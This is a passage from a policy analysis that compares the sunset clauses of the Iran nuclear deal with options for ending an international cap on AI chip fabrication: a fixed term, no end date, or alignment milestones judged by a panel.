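Governments would not get 400 attempts at a chip treaty, so defection would have little chance to start earlier with each attempt. If they behaved like the players of longer games, a cap with a known end date might hold for most of its term and then weaken in its last years. A cap with only a few rounds of decisions, like the four-year one above, could fail from the start. Late weakening is a much smaller problem than complete unravelling, but it would come just as governments were deciding what to do next.

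Uncertainty about the other side is one reason cooperation lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 result by Kreps and others showing that two rational players can cooperate until near the end if each thinks the other might be repaying cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Neither player wants to end a profitable arrangement early.

An expected renewal has a similar effect, because the last year of a term may then not be the last year of the cap. In the worked game, a country that keeps the cap in year 4 gets 65 points instead of 100. Four more years of mutual restraint would be worth 120 points more than four years of mutual cheating. If cheating would rule out a renewal, even a 30 percent chance of one makes restraint worthwhile in year 4, provided the next term also ends with a good chance of renewal.

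Countries deal with each other on many other matters, so a good record still helps them after a treaty ends. Finke expects countries to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations if members cannot physically shut down each other's AI development. A good reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which Finke considers uncertain.

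The game also leaves out that a state in Iran's position has little reason to cheat just before its limits expire, since it would risk punishment for something it could do lawfully a year later. An end date therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it. This makes the last-year argument look like a weaker objection to the JCPOA's dates than the concern that Iran could comply and wait for the limits to expire.

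Removing the end date can make a difference even though every treaty ends eventually. Kavka pointed out in 1983 that backward induction needs only a latest possible date that both sides know. But the two sides would also have to work out exactly when the future becomes too short to matter, and trust each other to have reached the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as implausible even for a shopkeeper and a customer. It seems no more plausible for two governments with a treaty of indefinite length.

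### Building fabs before the cap ends

A new fab takes years to build and equip. If a fabrication cap had a known end date, chipmakers could time their tool orders and construction to have a new fab ready the day the cap ended. This would comply with the cap unless it also covered factory equipment.

The time needed to build chip plants delays growth in output after a cap ends, but only if nobody has already started building. For example, a cap of four million accelerators a year would keep the world's stock at about 20 million if each chip lasted five years. Suppose chipmakers want to triple their output and need three years to build the plants. If the cap ended without warning, they could make little more than four million a year for the next three years, and the stock would stay near 20 million. If they had known the date and built in advance, they could make 12 million a year at once,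 and the stock would reach about 44 million after three years.

Finke raises the same concern about limits on training runs. AI developers who were confident that an agreement would lapse could use its last years to prepare for a larger effort. Negotiators could restrict preparation as well, but this would make the agreement harder to enforce. Finke adds that a known end date lets everyone with a stake in the outcome plan their lobbying around it. Chipmakers with finished but idle plants would presumably lobby hard against an extension.

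This argument has limits too. Advanced fabs are very expensive. A company that built one in anticipation of a cap ending would lose a great deal if governments renewed the cap, so any real chance of renewal would discourage early building. Removing the end date also wouldn't stop all early building, because companies would still build logic fabs for phones and PCs under a permanent cap and could later switch some of them to AI chips. The end date would matter most for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, where nearly all the demand comes from AI and companies would have little other reason to expand.

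The MIRI draft has no end date, so companies would have no expiry to plan for. But any member could leave with 12 months' notice, which creates a similar problem. The draft's strict rules on factory equipment are meant to guard against a country building up a chip industry inside the treaty and then leaving, much as Iran could have complied and waited for the limits to expire. The If Anyone Builds It notes to the related draft treaty show why this would be hard to avoid. Members could buy chips and chipmaking equipment from one another, while outsiders could not, and one of the main attractions of joining is the right to make AI chips without provoking a hostile response.

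### Would anyone sign it?

The usual objection to permanent limits is that the other side will refuse them. President Obama raised it within hours of Netanyahu's speech. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015), he told reporters that the prime minister had offered no viable alternative, and that without a deal Iran would speed up its programme with no limits and no outside view of what it was doing. In SBS's *Netanyahu warns that nuclear deal 'paves Iran's path' to a bomb*, a senior official said that demanding complete capitulation was not a plan and that no other country would support it.

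Netanyahu answered that Iran needed a deal more than the United States did, especially after oil prices had fallen, and would return to the talks if it walked away. The record of the negotiations gives this little support. Britain, France and Germany originally wanted Iran to suspend its centrifuge programme for ten years. According to Albright, 12 years of negotiation produced ten years of limits on a programme that kept running. Even during a war in 2026, Iran reportedly offered only five years.

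Brookings' reply is more practical, since it would accept looser limits in exchange for making them permanent. Governments could try the same with chips by setting a higher cap with no end date. It is hard to say whether this would be enough. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, and so to want a clear way out before they join.

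### What if the danger passes?

A permanent cap might also remain in place after the reason for it is gone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, so a cap with no end date need not last forever. But a single government could block this by refusing. A country that was behind in AI might prefer to keep its rivals capped long after the danger had passed, and Finke warns that some groups may work to preserve an agreement even once safe development is possible.

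This objection is much stronger for chips than for uranium. Albright argued that even ten or fifteen years after 2015, Iran would have no civilian reason to produce enriched uranium. If he was right, permanent limits would mainly have hurt Iran's pride and independence. AI chips already have many valuable uses, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI. An unnecessary year of a chip cap would probably do far more harm than an unnecessary year of limits on Iran's centrifuges.

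### What if a country leaves anyway?

Leaving out the end date does not force anyone to stay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Even if a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention allows it where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A country can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely case for an AI agreement would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

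Supporters of permanent limits can reply that such limits still make it clear who is in the wrong. Once a temporary limit expires, a country can expand lawfully, and anyone who wants to stop it must first persuade others that there is a problem. A permanent limit settles that argument in advance. This is a real advantage, but as Netanyahu himself said, inspectors "document violations; they don't stop them", and that is as true of permanent limits as of temporary ones.

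The stronger reply is that permanent limits on capacity preserve the time available to respond. If Iran had stayed at 5,060 IR-1s with 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, other countries would have had up to a year to act after it broke the rules, in 2035 as in 2016. A permanent fabrication cap would give similar warning only if it also kept countries from building spare fabs. Scher and colleagues try to preserve that warning time by removing or disabling a departing country's chipmaking equipment, though a government that had decided to leave might well refuse. Finke would shorten their 12-month notice period to four months, so that members could react in time if a non-member began building a data centre large enough to catch up with them.

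## The case for limits with a fixed term

Defenders of the JCPOA argued that Iran would never have agreed to permanent limits, and that 15 years of limits were much better than none. Few of them thought a 15-year term was better than permanent limits.

### What the dates bought

The United States had given up on permanent limits well before the final deal. Iran and the six powers wrote in an interim agreement of November 2013 that the final deal would have "a specified long-term duration to be agreed upon". After that, the negotiators argued over the number of years.

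Obama administration officials also pointed to the results of demanding more. For most of the decade after 2003, the United States insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether and backed the demand with increasingly severe sanctions. Iran still went from 164 centrifuges in 2003 to about 19,000 in 2013.

Richard Nephew, who had been the sanctions expert on the US negotiating team, defended the deal in *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off with the Iran nuclear deal than without it* (2015) by comparing it with having no deal rather than with an ideal one. Even the later years look tolerable on that comparison, because the best estimate of breakout time at the end of year 13, four to five months, is still longer than the two to three months Iran needed before the deal. After year 15 the advantage could have disappeared, but without a deal Iran might have reached the same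 point many years earlier.

President Obama gave the fullest public defence in a speech at American University in August 2015. He said that the ban on an Iranian bomb, the ban on weapons research and the inspections were permanent, and that only some limits on the peaceful programme would end after 15 years. "That's how arms control agreements work," he said, noting that the first SALT agreement with the Soviet Union lasted five years and the first START treaty 15. He argued that if Iran tried to build a bomb later, a future president would have the same options as in 2015, including military ones, and would know more about Iran's programme.

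The Soviet precedents support fixed terms less than they seem to, because SALT and START limited both sides, so both were free to expand when the treaties ended. The JCPOA limited only Iran's nuclear programme, and by the time the limits ended the other parties would already have lifted their sanctions. A fabrication cap that bound both the United States and China would be closer to SALT in this respect. The claim about future options is also partly wrong. Inspectors would have taught Western governments much about Iran's programme, but if Iran had complied and waited, it would have had a stronger economy and a larger, lawful enrichment industry by the time anyone wanted to stop it.

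Defenders of the deal also said that governments could use the time to negotiate an extension. In early 2018, American and European diplomats worked on a supplementary agreement that would have kept some limits in force after their end dates, but they had not reached agreement when President Trump withdrew from the deal that May. The Biden administration later said it wanted a "longer and stronger" agreement, but never negotiated one because talks on restoring the original deal failed.

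This record doesn't show whether Iran would have accepted an extension. Iran took no part in the 2018 talks, and its leaders rejected any change to the terms. They might have reconsidered if Washington had offered something new, such as lifting the American trade embargo that the JCPOA left mostly in place. But Iran would have had a strong bargaining position, because the limits would have ended anyway if it refused.

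### Iran's case for ordinary status

Iran's leaders regarded the limits as a temporary exception to rights that other NPT members had. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium under IAEA inspection, and no treaty caps their centrifuges. Iran said it had accepted extra limits to restore confidence in its intentions. Once it had kept to them for the agreed period, it saw no reason to be treated differently from other members.

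The other parties accepted this when they promised that they would eventually treat Iran's programme like that of any NPT member without nuclear weapons. Permanent limits on enrichment would have contradicted that promise by keeping Iran at a lower status than Japan. Under another clause, the deal sets no precedent for other countries.

This argument has some force beyond Iran. Countries without nuclear weapons joined the NPT partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. If powerful states could deny one member that access permanently, other members might doubt the promise made to them.

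The comparison with Japan has a serious weakness. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by hiding nuclear work for many years. Japan has no such record, and the IAEA has reached its broader conclusion there. Iran's enrichment limits would have ended in 2031 even if the IAEA had never reached that conclusion about Iran. So the Iranian argument works well against permanent limits, but it doesn't really explain why 15 years should be enough to end them.

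A country with few advanced fabs would probably object to a permanent fabrication cap in the same way. If the cap divided production according to current output, China would be held to its present share permanently. An end date would make the cap easier to accept, and so would a different division.

### Why states choose finite terms

More generally, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that governments choose finite terms when they don't know how an agreement's benefits will be divided. An agreement that is good for every government at signing can become a bad bargain for one of them after prices, technology or alliances change. A finite term insures against this by guaranteeing each government a chance to renegotiate.

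Renegotiating is burdensome, however, so governments also have a reason not to do it too often. Suppose, for example, that two countries agree on how to divide production under a fabrication cap. Each year, the division fits their circumstances less well, and neither knows which of them will lose. Each country counts this risk as a loss of 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. A new negotiation resets the yearly loss to 1 point, but each country loses 18 points by negotiating.

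| Length of term | Average yearly loss from outdated terms | Yearly share of negotiating cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 years | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 12 years | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 24 years | 12.5 | 0.75 | 13.25 |

Six years is the best term here. If the loss from outdated terms grew twice as fast, the best term would fall to four years. If each negotiation cost four times as much, the best term would rise to 12 years.

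Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that those made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a finite term. This is only a correlation, but the history of the NPT fits the theory well. In an earlier article, *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), she describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted that treaty to last indefinitely, while West Germany and Italy didn't want to commit forever when they couldn't foresee how it would affect them. The 25-year first term was a compromise.

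The theory fits the JCPOA less well. Koremenos argues that governments choose an end date so that they can renegotiate the terms. The JCPOA scheduled no such negotiation. Each limit would end on its set date, and Iran would have had little reason to bargain for a new one. Her work is therefore a better argument for finite terms with planned talks at the end than for sunset clauses like the JCPOA's.

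For a fabrication cap, the theory favours a short term because uncertainty about AI is very high, but a long one because negotiations between the United States and China over chip production would be slow and difficult. The theory also assumes that a badly timed end is a modest loss that the next agreement can repair. People who want a cap because they think advanced AI could kill everyone would not accept that assumption.

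### Longer terms and harder bargaining

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future makes cheating less attractive. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a longer future also makes an agreement harder to reach. Governments can usually choose among several possible deals, and they disagree over which is best. The longer the deal will last, the more each side gains from getting its preferred version, and the longer it is worth holding out. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer from having no deal while each waits for the other to give in.

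Suppose two countries disagree about how to divide chip quotas, and each would gain 4 points a year from its preferred division. Each loses 10 points for every year without a cap. If the cap will last five years, a country's preferred division is worth 20 points in total, so a country that expects to win should hold out for at most two years. If the cap will last 20 years, its preferred division is worth 80 points, and it could make sense to hold out for eight.

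This is probably the best theoretical argument for a fixed term, especially for anyone who thinks the first few years matter most. But with short terms, the parties have to bargain again each time a cap expires. Four five-year caps in a row would also allow up to eight years of holding out, two before each cap. The total delay could be the same as for a single twenty-year cap, but the first cap would start up to six years sooner.

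### The 2026 talks over length

The 2026 negotiations between the Trump administration and Iran come close to testing whether a deal requires a fixed term. They began with mediators suggesting a short term. Michigan Public (2026) cited an Al Jazeera report that Egypt, Turkey and Qatar had proposed that Iran halt enrichment for three years and send its highly enriched uranium abroad.

Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) reported in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* that US negotiators at the Geneva round in late February insisted on a deal with no expiration. They also demanded that Iran dismantle its sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz and hand over its enriched uranium. Iran rejected permanent limits. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it offered to pause most enrichment for three to five years, continue enriching a little uranium to 1.5 percent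 for a research reactor in Tehran, and then leave normal enrichment to a regional consortium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran met in Islamabad and began to argue over how long Iran should freeze uranium enrichment. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* quotes a source who said the United States had suggested "20 years at a minimum". Iran proposed a "single digit" period, which other press reports put at five years.

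By May Trump had publicly accepted a fixed term. "Twenty years is enough," he told reporters, but he wanted a better guarantee that it would be "a real 20 years" (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). The gap narrowed again in June. Vesti.az's *СМИ*, a Russian-language summary of New York Times reporting, reports that Iran offered ten years and American officials expected to settle on 15. On 14 June Trump suggested that he would accept 15 (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*), though Iran still wanted less.

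Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association welcomed this shift in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (2026), arguing that a permanent ban was unnecessary and would only drive Iran from the talks. She still wanted limits on enrichment after the suspension ended. Iran would have to show a practical need for the fuel, stay at reactor-grade levels and accept closer inspection than before. This answers part of the objection to the JCPOA's dates, because a looser limit would replace the one that expired. Governments could end a fabrication cap in the same way, by raising the ceiling in steps.

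On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. In it, Iran again promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, but the memorandum left enrichment to a final deal, which the two sides had 60 days to negotiate unless both agreed to an extension.

The short deadline of 60 days passed on 17 August, evidently without forcing an agreement. *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that both countries had violated the ceasefire and that the contacts through mediators had dealt little with nuclear issues.

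Later efforts went no better. Vice President JD Vance brokered a provisional peace agreement in September that quickly fell apart, according to Bogage (2026), in *Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*. In October Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity and did not want to rely on assurances of later cuts. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) notes that he might have been dropping the demand for zero enrichment or only describing a first step. Iran had proposed reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route it had closed during the war, and starting nuclear talks. The United States accepted some of Iran's seven conditions, but a senior Iranian official called the reply inadequate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*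 (2026).

On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) quotes him on 1 December as "not looking for an agreement in any way, shape, or form". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied on 5 December that talks were still possible if Washington was serious. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) quotes him calling the June memorandum an "available basis" for them.

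In the meantime, no agreed limit on enrichment is in force. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it probably survived. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA reported in November that vehicles were regularly moving around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to store the uranium. Inspectors have asked to see it as soon as possible.

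The talks support one part of the case for a fixed term. In less than four months, while bombing and blockading Iran, the United States reduced its demand from a permanent ban to 20 years and then to 15. Iran may have raised its offer from five years to ten, but it never accepted a permanent ban. If that much pressure could not produce one, the Obama administration was probably right that it could not have secured one in 2015.

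They don't show that a 15-year term would have been enough. By June the two sides may have been only five years apart, and they still failed to reach a deal. They also disagreed about the uranium stockpile, sanctions, inspections and the Strait of Hormuz, and any of these disputes could have prevented one.

These numbers are also not directly comparable with those in the JCPOA, because the 2015 deal let Iran keep enriching within limits, whereas the 2026 talks were about stopping almost completely. But the strikes in June 2025 had already brought Iran's enrichment to a standstill, so Iran would have given up less by pausing than in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says such comparisons are of limited use because Iran's programme has changed so much. It proposes judging a new deal by how much longer Iran would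 need to build a bomb and how quickly inspectors would notice an attempt.

### AI proposals that name a period

Several proposals to slow down AI include a time period in years or days. None of these proposals is a cap on chip fabrication, and the time periods serve different purposes.

The longest proposed period comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), starts with measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They include a ban on developing it, a ban on AI systems that rapidly improve other AI systems, and licences for developers of powerful models. Governments would use the time to build international institutions and then to learn how to make advanced AI safely. The bans would not lapse automatically after 20 years.

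*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with that risk. In the most favourable one, a strong international agreement limits how fast AI becomes more capable and removes most of the pressure to race, so developers can advance slowly while investing heavily in safety and security. Greenblatt gives roughly ten years as an example of a reasonably long slowdown. The figure is an assumption about what such an agreement might achieve, not a proposed expiry date.

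Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a much shorter limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggests that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and give the government power to block risky training. The wait would restart with each much stronger model, so it resembles a speed limit more than a sunset clause. Amodei opposes a general pause.

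### How long would a fabrication cap need?

A wait of 60 to 90 days may be long enough to test a model, but it would be far too short for a fabrication cap. The earlier example had a stock of 20 million accelerators that each last five years. If a cap halved production from four million a year to two million, the stock would be about half a million chips, or 2.5 percent, smaller after 90 days than without the cap, and ten million smaller after five years.

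A five-year cap would therefore reach its full effect just as it ended, while a ten-year cap would hold the stock at its lower level for another five years. In practice, the stock would decline more slowly at first, because most AI chips in use are fairly new and few would wear out in the first years. This suggests that the fixed term of a fabrication cap should be much longer than the life of a chip.

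Some of the effect would outlast the cap. If fabs went back to making four million chips a year, the stock would take another five years to return to 20 million. If chipmakers had built ahead and could make 12 million a year, it would take only one year.

Supporters of a fixed term can fairly say that ten years of slower growth would be useful even if the cap were never extended. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control advanced AI, and what they learned would remain after the cap ended. But governments would have to choose the end date when they signed the treaty, without knowing whether the research would take five years or 50.

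## The case for lifting a cap only when alignment milestones are met

A milestone rule would remove the need to guess how long the cap should last. The cap would stay in force until AI developers passed a stated test, whether that took five years or 50, and would end soon afterwards. If advanced AI is too dangerous to build until someone knows how to make it act as intended, lifting the cap before then would defeat its purpose, and keeping it long afterwards would be wasteful. Nobody would know in advance which year would be the cap's last, so there would be less incentive to cheat near the end, and chipmakers would find it harder to have new plants ready for the day it lifted.

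### The milestone in the Iran deal

The JCPOA contained a weak milestone. Under Annex V, Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA reported its broader conclusion about Iran, "whichever is earlier". On that day the EU would end most of its remaining nuclear sanctions, and the US government would seek to repeal sanctions it had until then only stopped applying.

Reaching the milestone could therefore bring relief forward, but missing it could not delay relief. The table shows how much this wording affects the year in which the limit would end, assuming a treaty with a ten-year date.

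| Rule | Milestone met in year 6 | Milestone met in year 15 | Milestone never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Date or milestone, whichever is earlier (the JCPOA's rule) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Milestone only | 6 | 15 | No end |
| Date or milestone, whichever is later | 10 | 15 | No end |

Under the JCPOA's rule, a limit can never last longer than it would with a date alone. This kind of milestone rewards a country for cooperating with inspectors, but gives no extra protection if the country fails to satisfy them.

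Hibbs (2015), in *The Aim of IAEA Verification in Iran*, reports that some officials had wanted a stricter rule making the broader conclusion a precondition for lifting the last sanctions. Others thought Iran had so much to explain about its past nuclear work that the IAEA could never reach that conclusion, and that a precondition would leave no chance of a deal. Iran also feared that its adversaries, particularly Israel, would make endless allegations for the inspectors to investigate. The compromise encouraged Iran to satisfy the IAEA within eight years but lifted the sanctions whether or not it did. An early broader conclusion would not have relaxed the limits on enrichment, which expired on fixed dates.

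The IAEA never reached the conclusion, so Transition Day fell on its latest possible date, 18 October 2023. Britain, France and Germany kept their sanctions anyway because Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for years. Iran called this unlawful, according to the Iranian state news agency IRNA (2024). A date written into an agreement may not lift restrictions if governments still have to act on it, and the same would be true of a milestone.

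### How inspectors reach a broader conclusion

An ordinary safeguards agreement lets the IAEA check the nuclear material that a country has declared. To reach the broader conclusion, inspectors must also be satisfied that the country has hidden nothing, so they need the wider access of the Additional Protocol. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, they must find no sign of diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities. Hibbs describes the work as collecting all available data on a country's nuclear history and judging whether it is consistent. The IAEA's staff make this judgement every year, and governments do not vote on it.

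Reaching the broader conclusion can take a long time. Japan's Additional Protocol came into force in December 1999, and the IAEA has reached the conclusion for Japan every year since 2004 (Shimizu, 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Morocco's protocol came into force in 2011, and the IAEA first reached the conclusion for Morocco in its review of 2024, about 13 years later. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 countries have the conclusion and 63 are still being evaluated. The number with the conclusion had risen by only three since 2021.

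For Iran, Hibbs estimated about six years with full cooperation, or perhaps less because the IAEA already knew a lot about the country. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, thought it could take less than four. He set out his view in *Legitimizing Iran's Nuclear Program with a Broader Conclusion* (2016), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal. He thought inspectors would first have to fill gaps in their knowledge of Iran's uranium mining and centrifuge work between 2005 and 2013. They would also need access to the people and military sites connected with its suspected weapons research.

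Iran applied the Additional Protocol for only five years, from January 2016 to February 2021. During that time, inspectors began asking about uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. The IAEA's director general later said that Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers, and that three of the sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. So the optimistic estimates were probably reasonable about the technical work, but they depended on cooperation that Iran did not give.

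The IAEA can also lose confidence in a country after reaching the conclusion. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records that inspectors could not repeat it for one country that had received it before. They have also been unable to reach it for Ukraine, through no fault of Ukraine's, because the war with Russia keeps them from checking some of the country's declared material. Under the JCPOA, the UN restrictions tied to the conclusion would have ended once the IAEA reported it for Iran, and a worse report the next year would not have restored them unless a party used snapback.

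### The conditions proposed for AI

The most detailed conditions come from MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once four things exist:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
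- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

They add that leaders may first want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and other problems. The conditions appear only in the explanation of the plan, and Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate. The treaty text has unlimited duration, so the milestones would guide governments but not bind them.

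The fourth condition affects what "lifting" would mean. In the staged version of the plan, countries would spend the halt working on alignment and preparing their societies. They would then build superintelligence with the safety and coordination arrangements still in place, rather than letting companies go back to racing each other.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but might also be too short. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than a short one that leaders must extend. They consider the objection that AI systems could quickly finish the alignment research themselves. They reply that early systems may not be good enough, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that researchers might be unable to trust either. They accept that relying on AI for this research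 might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but consider it too much of a gamble.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much shorter set of conditions in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only if scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and if the public strongly supported it.

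The words "will be done" make the first condition stricter than it may look, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. The second condition has nothing to do with alignment, since people might reject even safe superintelligence for fear of losing their jobs to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Public support would also be hard to define in China, which does not hold competitive national elections.

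Neither proposal ties these conditions to a fabrication cap, though MIRI's draft does include one milestone for chip production. A plant that had stopped production because inspectors could not track its chips could resume once the treaty's technical body declared that acceptable tracking was in place. Inspectors can check the tracking by inspecting the plant, but no inspection of a fab could show that researchers had solved alignment.

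### Writing the test

A treaty would need more exact wording than either proposal offers. The joint project is the easiest of MIRI's conditions to define, because whether it exists is a yes-or-no question. A treaty could define consensus as, say, 80 percent of a panel appointed in advance giving the same answer to a written question. The record of solved problems is harder to define, because someone would have to list the problems before knowing which would matter. Such tests might also fail to measure alignment, and even a fairly good test could go wrong if governments used it carelessly.

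Suppose a panel tests the best available methods once a year and has a 5 percent chance each time of passing methods that do not work. If researchers go ten years without a real solution, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. After 20 years it is about 64 percent. With annual tests, a false pass therefore becomes more likely the longer the problem stays unsolved.

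Requiring two passes in a row would cut the ten-year risk from 40 percent to about 2 percent, but it would lengthen the wait after researchers succeed. If a real solution passes four tests out of five, the average wait would rise from 1.25 tests to about 2.8. This seems a good trade, and it helps explain why Scher and colleagues want a record lasting years. But the calculation assumes that each year's mistakes are independent. If the same flaw in the test caused the mistake every time, repeating the test would add little, and the panel would need a different kind of test.

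### Who would decide

The IAEA's report would have triggered Transition Day without a vote. Governments could similarly let a technical body's report raise a fabrication cap without a vote. They would probably hesitate, since they would be giving up control over a decision with large military and economic consequences.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to agree on every change, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If a production cap had no end date, either country could keep it in place by refusing to lift it.

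A related draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. No member would have a veto, and the council would take most decisions by majority. Only ten members need to attend, so six votes could be enough to raise the treaty's limits on AI training. That seems too few for a decision that might be impossible to undo. The draft requires a two-thirds vote for special exemptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

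Resolution 2231 offers a rule somewhere between these. When the Joint Commission recommended approving a nuclear sale to Iran, the approval took effect unless the UN Security Council voted against it within five working days. Under a similar rule, a fabrication cap would rise after the technical body reported success, unless the members voted to stop it. If that vote required consensus, no country could hold up the release alone, even if the release was a mistake. The rule would therefore be safer for small increases than for ending the cap.

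### Releasing the cap in steps

A production cap has an advantage over a ban on large training runs because lifting the cap would take effect more gradually. A company with enough chips could start a previously banned run the day the ban ended, but after a cap ended, the world's stock of chips would still grow only as fast as fabs could make them.

In the earlier example, a cap of 2 million accelerators a year, with each chip lasting five years, would bring the stock down to 10 million. If governments then raised the cap to 4 million, the stock would grow to 12 million after one year, and they could still restore the original cap without having lost much. If they instead removed the cap entirely and chipmakers had spare plants ready to make 12 million a year, the stock would double to 20 million after one year.

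A clause could prevent this by limiting how fast the ceiling rises. At 25 percent a year, production would take just over three years to double, and the stock would reach only 10.5 million after the first year. The clause could also require a new finding before each increase, like the IAEA's annual review, and lower the ceiling if the panel reversed its finding. Lowering it would not remove chips already made, so the first increases should be the smallest.

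### Would the cap ever end?

The most serious objection is that a milestone clause could make the cap permanent in practice. Hibbs' account of the Iran talks shows that negotiators took this problem seriously, and the 63 countries still waiting for a broader conclusion suggest they were right to, although some began the process only recently. An alignment test could be worse, because a demand for "consensus" would let a determined minority of scientists delay the lifting of the cap indefinitely, and a country behind in AI could find reasons to agree with them.

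Supporters can reply that if nobody ever learns to make superintelligence safe, the cap should never end. This is a good answer if the cap stays because the danger remains, but not if it stays because the test is badly written or a government blocks the test for other reasons. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened.

A long wait also gives countries outside the agreement more time to catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a coalition that controlled the chip supply could limit this, because outsiders' chips would wear out and be hard to replace. The team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years, which is less reassuring for a cap that might last for decades.

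Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might end before anyone meets their conditions. Leaders could believe that a secret project was about to succeed and decide that building superintelligence themselves was the smaller risk. A treaty could plan for this by setting a backstop date, but if the cap lifted automatically on that date, as in the JCPOA, members could wait instead of meeting the milestones. It might be better to require a vote on the cap's future if the milestones hadn't been met after, say, 20 years, and to keep the cap in place unless members agreed to change it.

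### Who would control the judges?

A lot of money would depend on the panel's answer. Many of the people best qualified to judge alignment methods work for AI companies, which would gain from a pass. Other experts have argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they might never accept that a milestone had been met. Governments could try to influence the panel through appointments. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body for four years and can dismiss that person.

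The IAEA's record on this is mixed. Its staff have withheld the broader conclusion from dozens of countries, so inspectors can say no to governments that help fund them. But Heinonen points out that in December 2015 the agency left several questions about Iran's past weapons work unanswered, and its board, made up of governments, closed the matter anyway. Sanctions relief began a month later.

Publishing the test in advance and letting critics examine the evidence would help. A panel with equal numbers of industry scientists and sceptics would be harder to capture, but more likely to deadlock. The milestone would partly offset this risk by giving companies that wanted the cap lifted a reason to pay for alignment research, which they would not have if the cap ended on a fixed date.

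### A chip cap for an alignment problem

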